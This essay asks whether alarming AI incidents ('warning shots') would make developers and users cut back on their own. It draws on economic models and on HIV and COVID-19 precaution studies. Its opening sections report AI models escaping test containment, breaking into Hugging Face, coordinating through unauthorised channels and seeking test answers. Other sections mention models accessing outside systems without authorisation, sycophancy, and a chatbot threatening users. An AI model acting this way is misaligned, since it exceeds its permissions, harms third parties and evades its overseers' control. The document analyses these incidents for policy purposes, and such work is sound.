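# Would warning shots make firms and users voluntarily pull back from risky AI?

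## What a warning shot is and what pulling back would involve

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an alarming event that falls short of catastrophe but suggests that worse ones could follow. The phrase comes from gunnery, where a crew fires to miss so that the target turns back. Researchers who fear that future AI systems will cause disasters, through misuse or because people lose control of them, disagree about whether warning shots will come in time and whether anyone will heed them. On one hopeful view, they would make much regulation unnecessary, because alarmed companies would slow down and alarmed customers would stop buying. Judging that view requires defining the terms, because people use "warning shot" for very different events and "pulling back" can mean anything from cancelling a subscription to abandoning a model.

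### Carlsmith's account and the wider usage

The term "warning shot" entered the AI safety literature in a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano, according to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an online introduction to the field. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave it a fuller and fairly strict meaning. He worries about AI systems that seek power over people in ways nobody intended, because something is wrong with their objectives. Weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at foreseeing correction, so they are more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them. If the problem is real, developers should therefore see clumsy versions of it first. Carlsmith's examples are systems that lie to humans, break out of contained environments, get unauthorised access to resources or manipulate the channel that delivers their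 reward. He includes cases that researchers provoke on purpose in settings they are confident they can control. He excludes plain errors, such as the language model GPT-3 giving false information.

Carlsmith thought such events should worry people a great deal, but he doubted they would be enough. People may notice a problem without solving it, and a shallow fix can hide it. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid the lies that get caught. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings whether or not they are safer, because they can better predict what people will detect. And some developers will carry on because they judge the risk to be lower than others do, or will accept more risk for profit or advantage. This last reason bears most directly on voluntary restraint. Carlsmith compared the situation with climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse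 effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote. He conceded that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

Later definitions cover more kinds of event but differ on how much harm the event must do. AISafety.info describes a broad sense, in which any AI-caused event that inspires concern counts. The narrow sense includes only disasters such as mass death, so it would exclude an AI escape that someone foils in time. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) reserves "warning shot" for global catastrophes that raise concern about later ones, and uses "warning sign" for any event that raises such concern. In the same vocabulary, a "fire alarm" is an event that makes it common knowledge that the time to act has come.

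The history that AI Impacts collected gives a reason to prefer the broad sense, because the size of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the response. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did harm too small to measure, yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades afterward, although regulation was already tightening and utilities had cancelled many plants before the accident. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody and had little to do with genetically modified food, but AI Impacts lists it among the events behind Europe's turn against such food, when campaigners persuaded supermarkets to drop the products.

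For the question of restraint, a warning shot is best defined as an AI event, short of catastrophe, that makes people take a larger future danger seriously. Demonstrations and disclosures can qualify if they change people's minds. An event can qualify even if nobody acts on the new belief.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Without being told to, the models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) attributed the behaviour to the models' narrow aim of getting the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

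The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Many copies, working on separate tasks, shared what they found through channels that OpenAI had not authorised. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The models also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

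Hugging Face was the first to make the attack public, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. Its staff did not yet know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI's security team began investigating after an alert on 19 July. The next day, a week after the attack had ended, the team linked it to OpenAI's model, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July. The company later found that a monitoring system it already had, but had not applied to these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

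People with very different interests called the incident a warning shot. Nate Soares, co-author of a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called it "a warning shot to not make them smarter" in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also used the term, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*. Theo Bearman, a former British government official for AI regulation, told Common Dreams that it was "a quintessential warning shot". In its August account, OpenAI called the incident a warning shot for itself "and for the world".

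The 2026 incident also fits Carlsmith's strict sense of "warning shot". It matches three of the four examples he gave in 2021: escape from containment, unauthorised access, and an attempt to cheat the measure of success.

### Failures, near misses and laboratory findings

A warning shot is an incident that gives people reason to expect something worse from later systems, even if the damage so far is slight. An ordinary product failure does little harm beyond what it has already done. If a chatbot misquotes a shop's refund policy, for example, somebody loses money, and fixing the chatbot solves the problem.

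A near miss is harm that almost happened, and it serves as a warning only if somebody interprets it as one. One of OpenAI's teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the people who later handled the security response did not learn how significant this was. After OpenAI's disclosure, its rival Anthropic searched its own records and found three near misses since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. The Office of Rep. Lieu, which published an article by the California congressman calling all these incidents warning shots, noted one difference, which was that an outside vendor had given the Claude models internet access by mistake. Those events changed no one's mind for months and became warnings only when somebody went looking for them. People can also always take a near miss as a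 sign that the danger is overblown, since nothing terrible happened.

A laboratory finding is misbehaviour that researchers observe in conditions they control, with no outsider affected. Carlsmith would count it as a warning shot. Under the broader definition, it becomes one only if it persuades people beyond the laboratory, which usually requires publication and often more. If containment fails, as it did in OpenAI's test, the misbehaviour no longer counts as a laboratory finding.

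### Which events are likely to move people

Six tests help to predict whether an event will have much effect.

- **Timely:** it comes early enough for people to respond.
- **Visceral:** people outside the field notice it and feel it.
- **Sudden:** it happens over a short period, before people can get used to it.
- **Unexpected:** it departs from what observers had already predicted.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it.
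- **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more of it.

The backlash test should be treated separately from the other five because it measures part of the response they are meant to predict. If an event had to cause a backlash to count as a warning shot, the claim that warning shots produce restraint would be almost true by definition.

The Hugging Face incident is the clear case, though it does not pass every test. It was sudden, and the attribution is very firm because the developer named its own models. Some people still denied that it showed anything about AI. One told Platformer, a technology newsletter, that "the only intent comes from the prompt", but that objection is about blame and does not dispute the AI's part in the events. The incident was timely in that no catastrophe had occurred, although OpenAI expects other developers' models,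 including freely downloadable ones, to match these abilities soon. It surprised some more than others. OpenAI called it unprecedented, while Hugging Face said the industry had been forecasting such attacks. It does worst on the visceral test, because nobody was hurt and no service that ordinary people depend on stopped working.

The backlash that followed mostly called for oversight. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, a House bill appeared that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, lawmakers were demanding information from the company (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Yet OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that defenders need more AI. OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models, so an event like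 this can also lead people to buy AI out of fear.

The encryption disclosure of 5 December 2026 is a much more doubtful warning shot. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The news was sudden and timely, because the companies saw no immediate threat to the public and had told the US government first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. But outsiders could see little, and the danger was only partly attributable to AI, which found the flaws but, as the companies pointed out, they had always been in the mathematics. No model misbehaved, so the disclosure was not a warning shot in Carlsmith's sense.

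The recommended response was also a faster move to newer encryption standards, which both companies now plan to complete in the first half of 2027. This guards against what AI can do but leaves AI development unchanged. The companies even cited the episode as a reason to test their models' code-breaking abilities, since early discovery gives defenders time.

### Who can pull back, and how

Pulling back means responding to an AI system's risk by stopping, delaying or restricting its development or use, or by paying for safeguards. A company that drops an AI tool because it is too expensive has not pulled back in this sense. Several groups can pull back, including frontier developers, which train the most capable models, and business customers, which buy AI services and use them in their own work.

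| Who | Stop or delay | Restrict | Add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | End a training run, hold back a release | Keep a model internal, limit its permitted uses | Monitor models, isolate test systems, hire outside auditors |
| Business customers | Cancel a contract, postpone a roll-out | Keep AI away from sensitive data, require human approval | Pay staff to check its work, strengthen security |
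| Individual users | Close an account | Refuse an AI agent access to email or money | Choose a better-protected product, check its answers |
| Investors | Decline to fund a developer | Attach conditions to the money | Press for a larger safety budget |
| Insurers | Refuse cover | Exclude losses caused by AI | Charge less for well-tested systems |

These groups differ in how much influence they have over a risky model. The model behind most of the July break-in was never on sale, so no customer could have declined to use it. Customers can affect such a model only indirectly, through the revenue that pays for research. OpenAI could act immediately, and it deactivated the model and blocked its own researchers from accessing it. Investors also have influence, but they may use it to discourage pulling back. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that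 investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful.

Using one AI product less does not necessarily reduce total risk, because of substitution, which means moving a risky activity to another supplier, product or place instead of reducing it. Suppose a business moves *q* tasks from product A, which carries an average risk *a* per task, to product B, with risk *b*. The total risk changes by *q*(*b* − *a*). If the products are equally risky, the total stays the same. If B has weaker safeguards, the total rises, even though A's falling sales look like a public retreat from AI.

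Hugging Face's response to the attack shows how easily users can switch from one AI model to another. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on their own machines. Their purpose was defensive, and they said they were not arguing against safeguards, but someone with a harmful purpose could make the same switch.

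Risk can also fall while use stays level, and a count of users or subscriptions would not show the change. When OpenAI reran the kind of test involved in the incident with the instructions and software controls used in its public product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

### Voluntary precaution, mandates and the ground between

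A voluntary precaution is a risk-reducing step that no law or official order requires. A mandate is a legal requirement to take a precaution, backed by enforcement. The same act can change category. A 2023 executive order required frontier developers to share safety-test information with the US government, but that requirement ended when the Trump administration rescinded the order (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed a different order, creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. How voluntary it is to take part in such a scheme depends on what happens to a company that refuses.

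The bills that followed the July incident propose mandates. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems. A bill isn't binding until it passes, but it can change behaviour sooner because a company may restrain itself in the hope of avoiding a stricter rule.

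Liability also belongs in this grey area. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Such a rule would not require any particular safeguard, so a company that added monitoring to avoid paying would be acting voluntarily by the definition above, even though it may be more worried about lawsuits than about its models. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued for an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, which would be closer to a mandate on a single firm. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

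Companies can also organise restraint among themselves. After the incident, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other firms announced a voluntary safety alliance. In a statement from the consumer group Public Citizen, *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, J.B. Branch replied that such initiatives are no substitute for government rules. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter did not order or stop any work, but in it people able to pull back asked for help to do so together.

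This makes motives hard to judge. When OpenAI announced its new safeguards and a pause in some of its training on 26 August, the first House bill was a month old. The company may have been alarmed by its own models, wanted to prevent legislation, or both, and the safeguards would look the same in each case. Whether OpenAI keeps them if the threat of legislation fades would be better evidence of its motives.

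## The argument that alarm alone would reduce the risk

The hopeful view of warning shots does not rely on the threat of legislation. It holds that people who see the danger will cut back in their own interest, and that their separate decisions will add up to a safer world. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. People notice the danger and attribute it correctly.
2. Those who notice bear enough of the harm to care.
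3. They have an affordable precaution.
4. Their restraint lowers total risk and does not merely move it.
5. The restraint lasts as long as the danger.

The argument works only if all five premises hold at once. If each premise held for 80% of the risk, independently of the others, alarm could remove at most about a third of the risk (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Optimists and doubters

Most of the debate about warning shots concerns governments, and neither camp has said much about voluntary restraint. Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) attacked "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society will ignore the danger until it is too late. He argued that people think ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally care about AI not killing them. He also argued that AI abilities grow noticeably over years, which leaves time to demonstrate failures and study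 them. He pointed to the American executive order, the British safety summit and the scientists' public warning about extinction, all of which came in 2023, when AI had done little harm.

Barnett, however, predicted regulation. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035, with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about badly drafted rules than about a lack of rules. His reasons support the premise that people will notice, but they don't show that anyone will hold back voluntarily.

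*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an essay on what COVID-19 implied for threats to human survival, comes closer to addressing voluntary restraint. It collected predictions about the pandemic that proved too gloomy, including some about how far people would comply with restrictions. It attributed these errors to a consistent short-term aversion to danger among most governments and individuals. If that is right, the effect of alarm about AI would depend heavily on whether the risk feels short-term.

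Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, drew a more pessimistic lesson from the same pandemic, observing that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few researchers do this work and no large industry depends on it, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Readers replied that governments had handled other threats well, citing the Y2K computer bug and the tracking of asteroids. One suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down for a couple of years without any change in policy. Soares's argument does not rule this out, because he was doubting governments, but the commercial interests he described put the most direct pressure on companies.

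The optimists gained some evidence on 12 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, and according to Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

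### Noticing the danger and blaming the right cause

A new technology can alarm people out of proportion to its early damage. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined an AI-made virus that killed about 1,000 people, and predicted that the public would forget it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected, in an exchange that Barnett quotes, that people understand oil spills and do not expect one to lead to many more. They do expect one accident to lead to more when a technology is poorly understood and grows more powerful every year. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, alarmed at least one person in this way. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says its writer found the arguments for catastrophe intellectually convincing in 2022 but remained sceptical "deep down" until the attack.

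Small disasters can also reassure people. Yudkowsky (2008), writing about errors in judging large risks, argued that people treat the small hazards they have lived through as an upper limit on risk. For example, a town that has minor floods every year prepares only for minor floods. On this view, a run of minor AI incidents could lead people to expect that future ones will be minor too.

A warning shot might also confuse people. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagined an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. The first reports blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty software update at another, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, concluded that an event works as a warning only for people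 who already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn of the dangers, the response was weak, and Fortune gave a similar explanation, that there was no public backlash yet to carry his message.

Correct attribution would be especially hard after a pandemic. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) pointed out that scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and that a virus designed with AI's help might show no sign of it. The company whose model helped might not have kept records, or might prefer to hide them.

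People can correctly attribute an incident to AI and still draw the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, describes a hypothetical terrorist who tricks an AI system into helping build a bioweapon. Developers might respond that the system was too stupid to spot the trick and that the solution is to build a smarter one. Alarm is therefore most likely to be directed at the right target when a developer identifies its own misbehaving system, as OpenAI did, and least likely when a person misuses AI out of sight.

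### Who bears the harm

Alarm raises people's estimate of the danger, but their behaviour also depends on who would suffer. Let *b* be the benefit that a person gets from using an AI system, and *p* the probability, as that person sees it, that this use will cause a serious accident. If the accident happens, private harm *h* falls on the user and external harm *H* falls on everyone else. A person who considers only their own interest abstains when

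*p* · *h* > *b*,

while society gains from the abstention when

*p* · (*h* + *H*) > *b*.

The gap between the two rules is *p* · *H*, the expected harm to other people.

Suppose that benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the population, that *h* is 10,000 and that *H* is 90,000. Before any alarm, people estimate *p* at 0.05%. The expected private harm is 0.05% of 10,000, or 5, so the 5% of people whose benefit is below 5 abstain. The expected total harm is 0.05% of 100,000, or 50, so society would do best if 50% abstained. An alarm then raises *p* to 0.5%, and *p* later falls to 0.25% as the memory fades.

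| | Perceived *p* | Expected private harm | People who abstain | Expected total harm | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.05% | 5 | 5% | 50 | 50% |
| Just after it | 0.5% | 50 | 50% | 500 | 100% |
| Once memory fades | 0.25% | 25 | 25% | 250 | 100% |

Ten times as many people abstain after the alarm, but the shortfall from the social optimum grows slightly, from 45 percentage points to 50, because the alarm also shows that more people should abstain. Everyone would abstain out of self-interest only if *p* reached 1%, whereas society gains from universal abstention once *p* reaches 0.1%.

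A tenfold rise in perceived danger is large, but *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a forecasting study in which sceptics predicted one. They expected to raise their estimate of AI doom from 0.1% to 1.0% if evaluators found a system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would be a very strong finding.

Responsiveness, as economists would call it, is how much precaution changes when perceived danger changes by a given amount. Here each extra 0.1 percentage points of *p* adds 10 percentage points of abstention, but only because benefits are spread evenly. If everyone's benefit lay between 60 and 100, the same alarm would lead nobody to abstain, because the expected private harm of 50 would still be less than anyone's benefit.

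The best case for self-interest comes from an economic model by Charles Jones of Stanford. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how much a society should spend if its members cared only about their own lives. If *s* is the share of income they spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of life.

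For a cautious estimate, he assumed that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. In his full model, the optimum was 15.8% of GDP with baseline assumptions and averaged above 8% when he varied them. Spending nothing made sense mainly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

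However, the single decision-maker in Jones's model represents everybody, and the model's effectiveness term measures the effect of everyone spending together. For one of 340 million Americans deciding alone, that term would be 340 million times smaller, and the cautious estimate would justify spending far less than a cent, so a person can want society to spend heavily and still have no selfish reason to contribute.

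In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) made a related objection to Jones's comparison with COVID-19. People who stayed at home during the pandemic reduced their own risk more than anyone else's, but someone who helps prevent human extinction gets the same protection as those who do nothing.

She compared AI with asteroids, where the benefits of protection are also shared. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA. Yet by her rough calculation, US spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones's approach would suggest. Self-interest therefore motivates people much more to prevent accidents that hit the user, such as an agent deleting their files, than to prevent a catastrophe that hits everyone.

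### Whether a cheap precaution exists

Many users can limit the danger without giving up AI, for example by checking its answers or keeping an agent out of their email. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found people sharing warnings and proposing disclosure rules in online discussions, even where no formal safeguards existed. Users may also pay for reassurance. In an experiment on personalised AI, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found that participants consistently overpaid for labels disclosing the privacy risk, which suggests that a market for independent checking could work. Developers also have some inexpensive options, such as extending their existing monitoring to internal tests.

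But a precaution is useful only if it deals with the cause, and AI developers often don't know the cause. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement contrasted them with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to a probable source, a worn wire near a leaky cooling line. They could also see how the pure-oxygen cabin had made it worse. Of the seven spacecraft NASA later sent to land on the moon, six succeeded. AI developers, by contrast, typically retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour becomes rare. The supplement's example was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide.

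Users frightened by a warning shot can often protect themselves without giving up much, but even a frightened developer may have to choose between a superficial fix and a costly delay if it cannot find the fault behind the incident.

### Whether restraint removes risk or moves it

Suppose the true probability in the worked example was 0.5% all along, so the alarm only corrected a mistake. Each user then causes an expected harm of 500. Among 100 people, the alarm cuts the number of users from 95 to 50 and the total expected harm from 47,500 to 25,000.

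That assumes the 45 people who abstain give up the activity altogether. If half of them switch to an equally risky product, the expected harm falls only to 36,250. If half switch to a product that they think is safe but is actually twice as risky, the expected harm returns to 47,500, its level before the alarm.

Customers can also lower the risk immediately by switching to a safer supplier, which gives its rivals a reason to improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argued that markets have a key role in getting developers to accept independent audits, but warned that market pressure might be too weak because prices don't reflect harm to third parties. Customers can reward only the safety they can see, and they have the most reason to reward safety that protects themselves.

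Chevalier argued that if the United States constrained its AI development, countries with a greater need for quick economic gains might respond by taking more risk. The July incident led to calls for more defensive AI, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that most of the backlash after AI-assisted attacks on power or water supplies would also turn into demand for defensive AI.

### How long restraint lasts

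Because AI abilities grow visibly over years, as Barnett points out, people should keep being reminded of the risk. Some precautions also outlast the fear that prompted them. For example, once a company has built a human approval step into its software, the step stays until the company decides to remove it.

Fear tends to wear off, and successful precautions speed this up by removing the evidence of danger. *Pandemic Ethics* (2020) notes that engineers worked hard to fix the Y2K bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits. Although some things still went wrong, including spy satellite failures and incorrect prenatal test results for more than 150 women, many people now remember the threat as hype.

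Alarm also fades with repetition. The essayist Gwern, in a comment reproduced in the discussion of Elmore's post, described how people got used to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft kept adjusting it, nothing terrible happened, and people began treating the threats as a joke.

In the worked example, when *p* slips to 0.25%, 25 people return to the product and expected harm rises from 25,000 to 37,500, which undoes more than half of the improvement. Expected harm can also rise even if nobody forgets. If more capable systems doubled the true probability to 1% while people still believed it was 0.5%, the 50 remaining users would cause an expected harm of 50,000, more than all 95 users did before the alarm.

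### What the example leaves out

In the example, people can only use AI or abstain, though many would take a smaller precaution. The example also assumes that nobody else can reduce the damage. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) urged more adaptation, by which they mean reducing the expected harm from a given level of AI use. Successful adaptation would lower *h* and *H*, so society would need less abstention.

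The people in the example also act on a definite probability. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, known odds of a privacy leak had no detectable effect on whether participants adopted AI, while unclear odds reduced adoption substantially. An unexplained incident might therefore produce more restraint than the rule predicts, and an investigation that quantified the risk might undo some of that restraint.

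The most important omission may be concern for other people. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) argues that worry about AI's effects on society affects whether people use it, especially among women. Even slight concern for others has a large effect when external harm is large. If people gave harm to others a tenth of the weight they gave harm to themselves, they would act as though *h* were 19,000, and the alarm would lead 95% of them to abstain instead of 50%.

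Insurance makes firms less likely to pull back. In a simulation of firms deciding whether to use AI, *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) found that adoption reached 84% when firms could insure against their losses and 75% when they could not. In the example, a policy that paid for half of *h* would halve abstention without reducing the harm to outsiders, unless the insurer required safeguards.

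The example also treats each person's benefit as fixed. In the formal model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), people measure themselves against competitors, so widespread AI use penalises anyone who holds back. They would all prefer a world with less AI, but each has a reason to keep using it.

Finally, alarmed people can act as voters. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents who saw more risk in AI more strongly preferred regulation aimed at safety. They might want such rules without changing their own habits, and the example shows why that would be reasonable. Someone whose benefit from AI is 80 carries on after the alarm because their expected private harm is only 50. But half the population carries on too, and if the external harm spreads evenly, other people's use does this person another 225 of harm. A law that stopped everyone would take away this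 person's benefit of 80 but spare them 275 of harm.

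## Epidemics: precaution that follows visible danger

Epidemics are well suited to measuring how far people cut back when danger rises. The danger varies by week and place, officials publish case counts, and governments order precautions in some places while leaving people elsewhere to decide for themselves. Economists have used HIV and COVID-19 to estimate how strongly people respond to infection around them and how much legal orders add to that response.

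### HIV and the demand for condoms

Some medical models of AIDS assumed that people would carry on as before while the disease spread. Posner and Philipson (1993), in *Private Choices and Public Health*, argued that such models predicted too many infections, because frightened people change what they do. Richard Posner, a federal judge, and Tomas Philipson, an economist, treated unprotected sex as a trade from which both partners expect to gain. As Eskridge and Weimer explained in *The Economics Epidemic in an AIDS Perspective* (1994), a critical review of the book, the first partner's expected gain is

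*B* − *C* · (1 − *P*₁) · *P*₂,

where *B* is the benefit, *C* is the cost of catching HIV, *P*₁ is the chance that the first partner already has the virus and *P*₂ is the chance that the other partner has it. As HIV spreads locally, *P*₂ rises, the expected gain shrinks and more people insist on a condom. Neither partner's sum includes the people they might infect later, so this is a rule about private harm, like the one for a self-interested AI user.

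*The responsiveness of the demand for condoms* (Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson, 1996) tested this idea on young Americans in a national survey that ran through the 1980s. *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999) describes the sample as 8,924 people aged 25 to 27, sorted into four groups by the share of people in their home state who had AIDS. In 1984, when AIDS was still rare, condom use did not differ between the groups. In 1988 and 1990, it rose step by step from the least affected states to the most affected. Single men in cities, who faced more risk than most, were among those whose use grew fastest. Married people, who faced little new risk, did not respond to local prevalence. Rising prevalence accounted for more than half of the growth in condom use among young adults in the second half of the decade.

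The size of the response is less certain. Ahituv and his colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in prevalence made the most responsive groups up to 50% more likely to use a condom. That estimate can hold only for small changes in prevalence, since condom use can't pass 100%. Auld (2006), in *Estimating Behavioral Response to the AIDS Epidemic*, found a smaller response among gay men in San Francisco. When local prevalence rose by 10%, the average man reduced risky behaviour by about 5%. High-risk men responded less than low-risk men, which makes an epidemic harder to control because the people who take the most risks also spread the virus most.

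Precaution is hard to study partly because it changes the danger it responds to. A city where everyone uses condoms will have little HIV, so a simple comparison of cities could suggest that people take the most care where the risk is lowest. Guillon and Thuilliez (2015), in *HIV and Rational risky behaviors*, reviewed 189 studies from 1990 to 2013. Of the 167 quantitative studies, 55.7% contained a correlation between higher risk and greater caution. These correlations are some evidence that people respond to risk, because precaution's effect on prevalence would tend to hide that response. But of the ten studies that used an objective measure of risk, only one directly measured the response to prevalence and properly accounted for this effect. The review also cites a relapse in precaution in the United States after effective treatment arrived in 1996 and made HIV infection less harmful.

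Posner and Philipson also argued that free choice was bringing the United States close to an efficient level of HIV infection, and that the government needed to do little beyond targeted education. Eskridge and Weimer objected that many people who caught the virus had never made an informed choice. Nobody knew the virus existed before 1982, and some partners lied. People whose friends took risks without visible harm might conclude that the risk was small. In the mid-1980s many teenagers in large American cities did not know that condoms lowered the risk or that AIDS had no cure. By 1990–91 they knew much more, partly because of government programmes, including laws in more than 30 states that required schools to teach about HIV. Much of the voluntary caution therefore depended on information about the danger, which often came from a government.

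### Why precaution slows an epidemic without ending it

Economists call the general pattern prevalence-elastic behaviour. The elasticity measures responsiveness to the danger of infection as the percentage by which precaution rises when prevalence rises by 1%. Auld's estimate for San Francisco corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5.

An outbreak grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other. In Philipson's notation, that happens when

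*β* · *S* / (*w* + *m*) > 1,

where *β* is the rate at which an infected person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, *S* is the share of the population that still is, and 1 / (*w* + *m*) is the average time for which someone stays infectious. Fear lowers the top of the fraction. As cases mount, people avoid risky contact, which reduces *β*, or get vaccinated, which reduces *S*. Once the fraction falls to one, the outbreak stops growing. In a standard epidemiological model, an uninfected person's chance of catching the disease rises with the number of people who have it. If people respond strongly enough, that chance can fall instead.

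The same response makes the disease hard to eradicate. When cases become rare, people see less reason to protect themselves, so more people go unprotected and the fraction climbs back above one. Philipson showed that private demand for a vaccine cannot eradicate a disease that can spread in an unprotected population, provided that the vaccine costs something and people stop wanting it once cases are rare enough. Neither more competition among vaccine makers nor foresight among buyers changes this result. When he wrote, about forty vaccines were on the market, and only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its disease.

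When a public programme vaccinates only part of the population, the disease becomes rarer and everyone else has less reason to get vaccinated. A programme can also come too late. Once an epidemic has frightened people into protecting themselves, a subsidy pays them for something they would have done anyway.

### American businesses in 2020

Economists had much better data during COVID-19, because phones record where people go. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used records from almost 45 million phones, about a tenth of those in the United States, to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March 2020 and the week of 12 April.

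Visits to a business were about half their usual level when its county had a stay-at-home order, but that figure doesn't isolate the order's effect, because the virus was frightening customers and prompting orders at the same time. To separate the effect of orders from that of fear, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area that forms one local economy, where the rules differed between counties. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. On this comparison, an order reduced visits by only about 7%. They attributed 7 points of the 60-point fall in visits to orders and the rest to people's own decisions.

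Several checks supported the estimate. It was nearly the same in zones where only one side ever had an order as in zones where both sides had one but at different times. Customers did not rush to the shops in the week before an order, and they did not travel further to avoid one. Visits fell by 8% when governments imposed orders and rose by 5% when they lifted them, and the difference in size between the two changes could be due to chance.

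Several patterns suggest that people stayed away because they feared infection. Visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, even among counties in the same commuting zone. Taken at face value, that relationship implies that rising deaths reduced visits by about 30%, or half of the total fall. Customers also avoided crowds, an easy precaution that let them keep shopping. At the low point, the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry had lost over 70% of their visits, while the quietest fifth had lost about 45%.

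Orders did more to change where people went than to keep them at home. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to groceries and other food shops by 27%. Orders that closed "non-essential" businesses sent customers to "essential" ones. Because of this substitution, a study of restaurants alone would have greatly overestimated how much the rules kept people at home.

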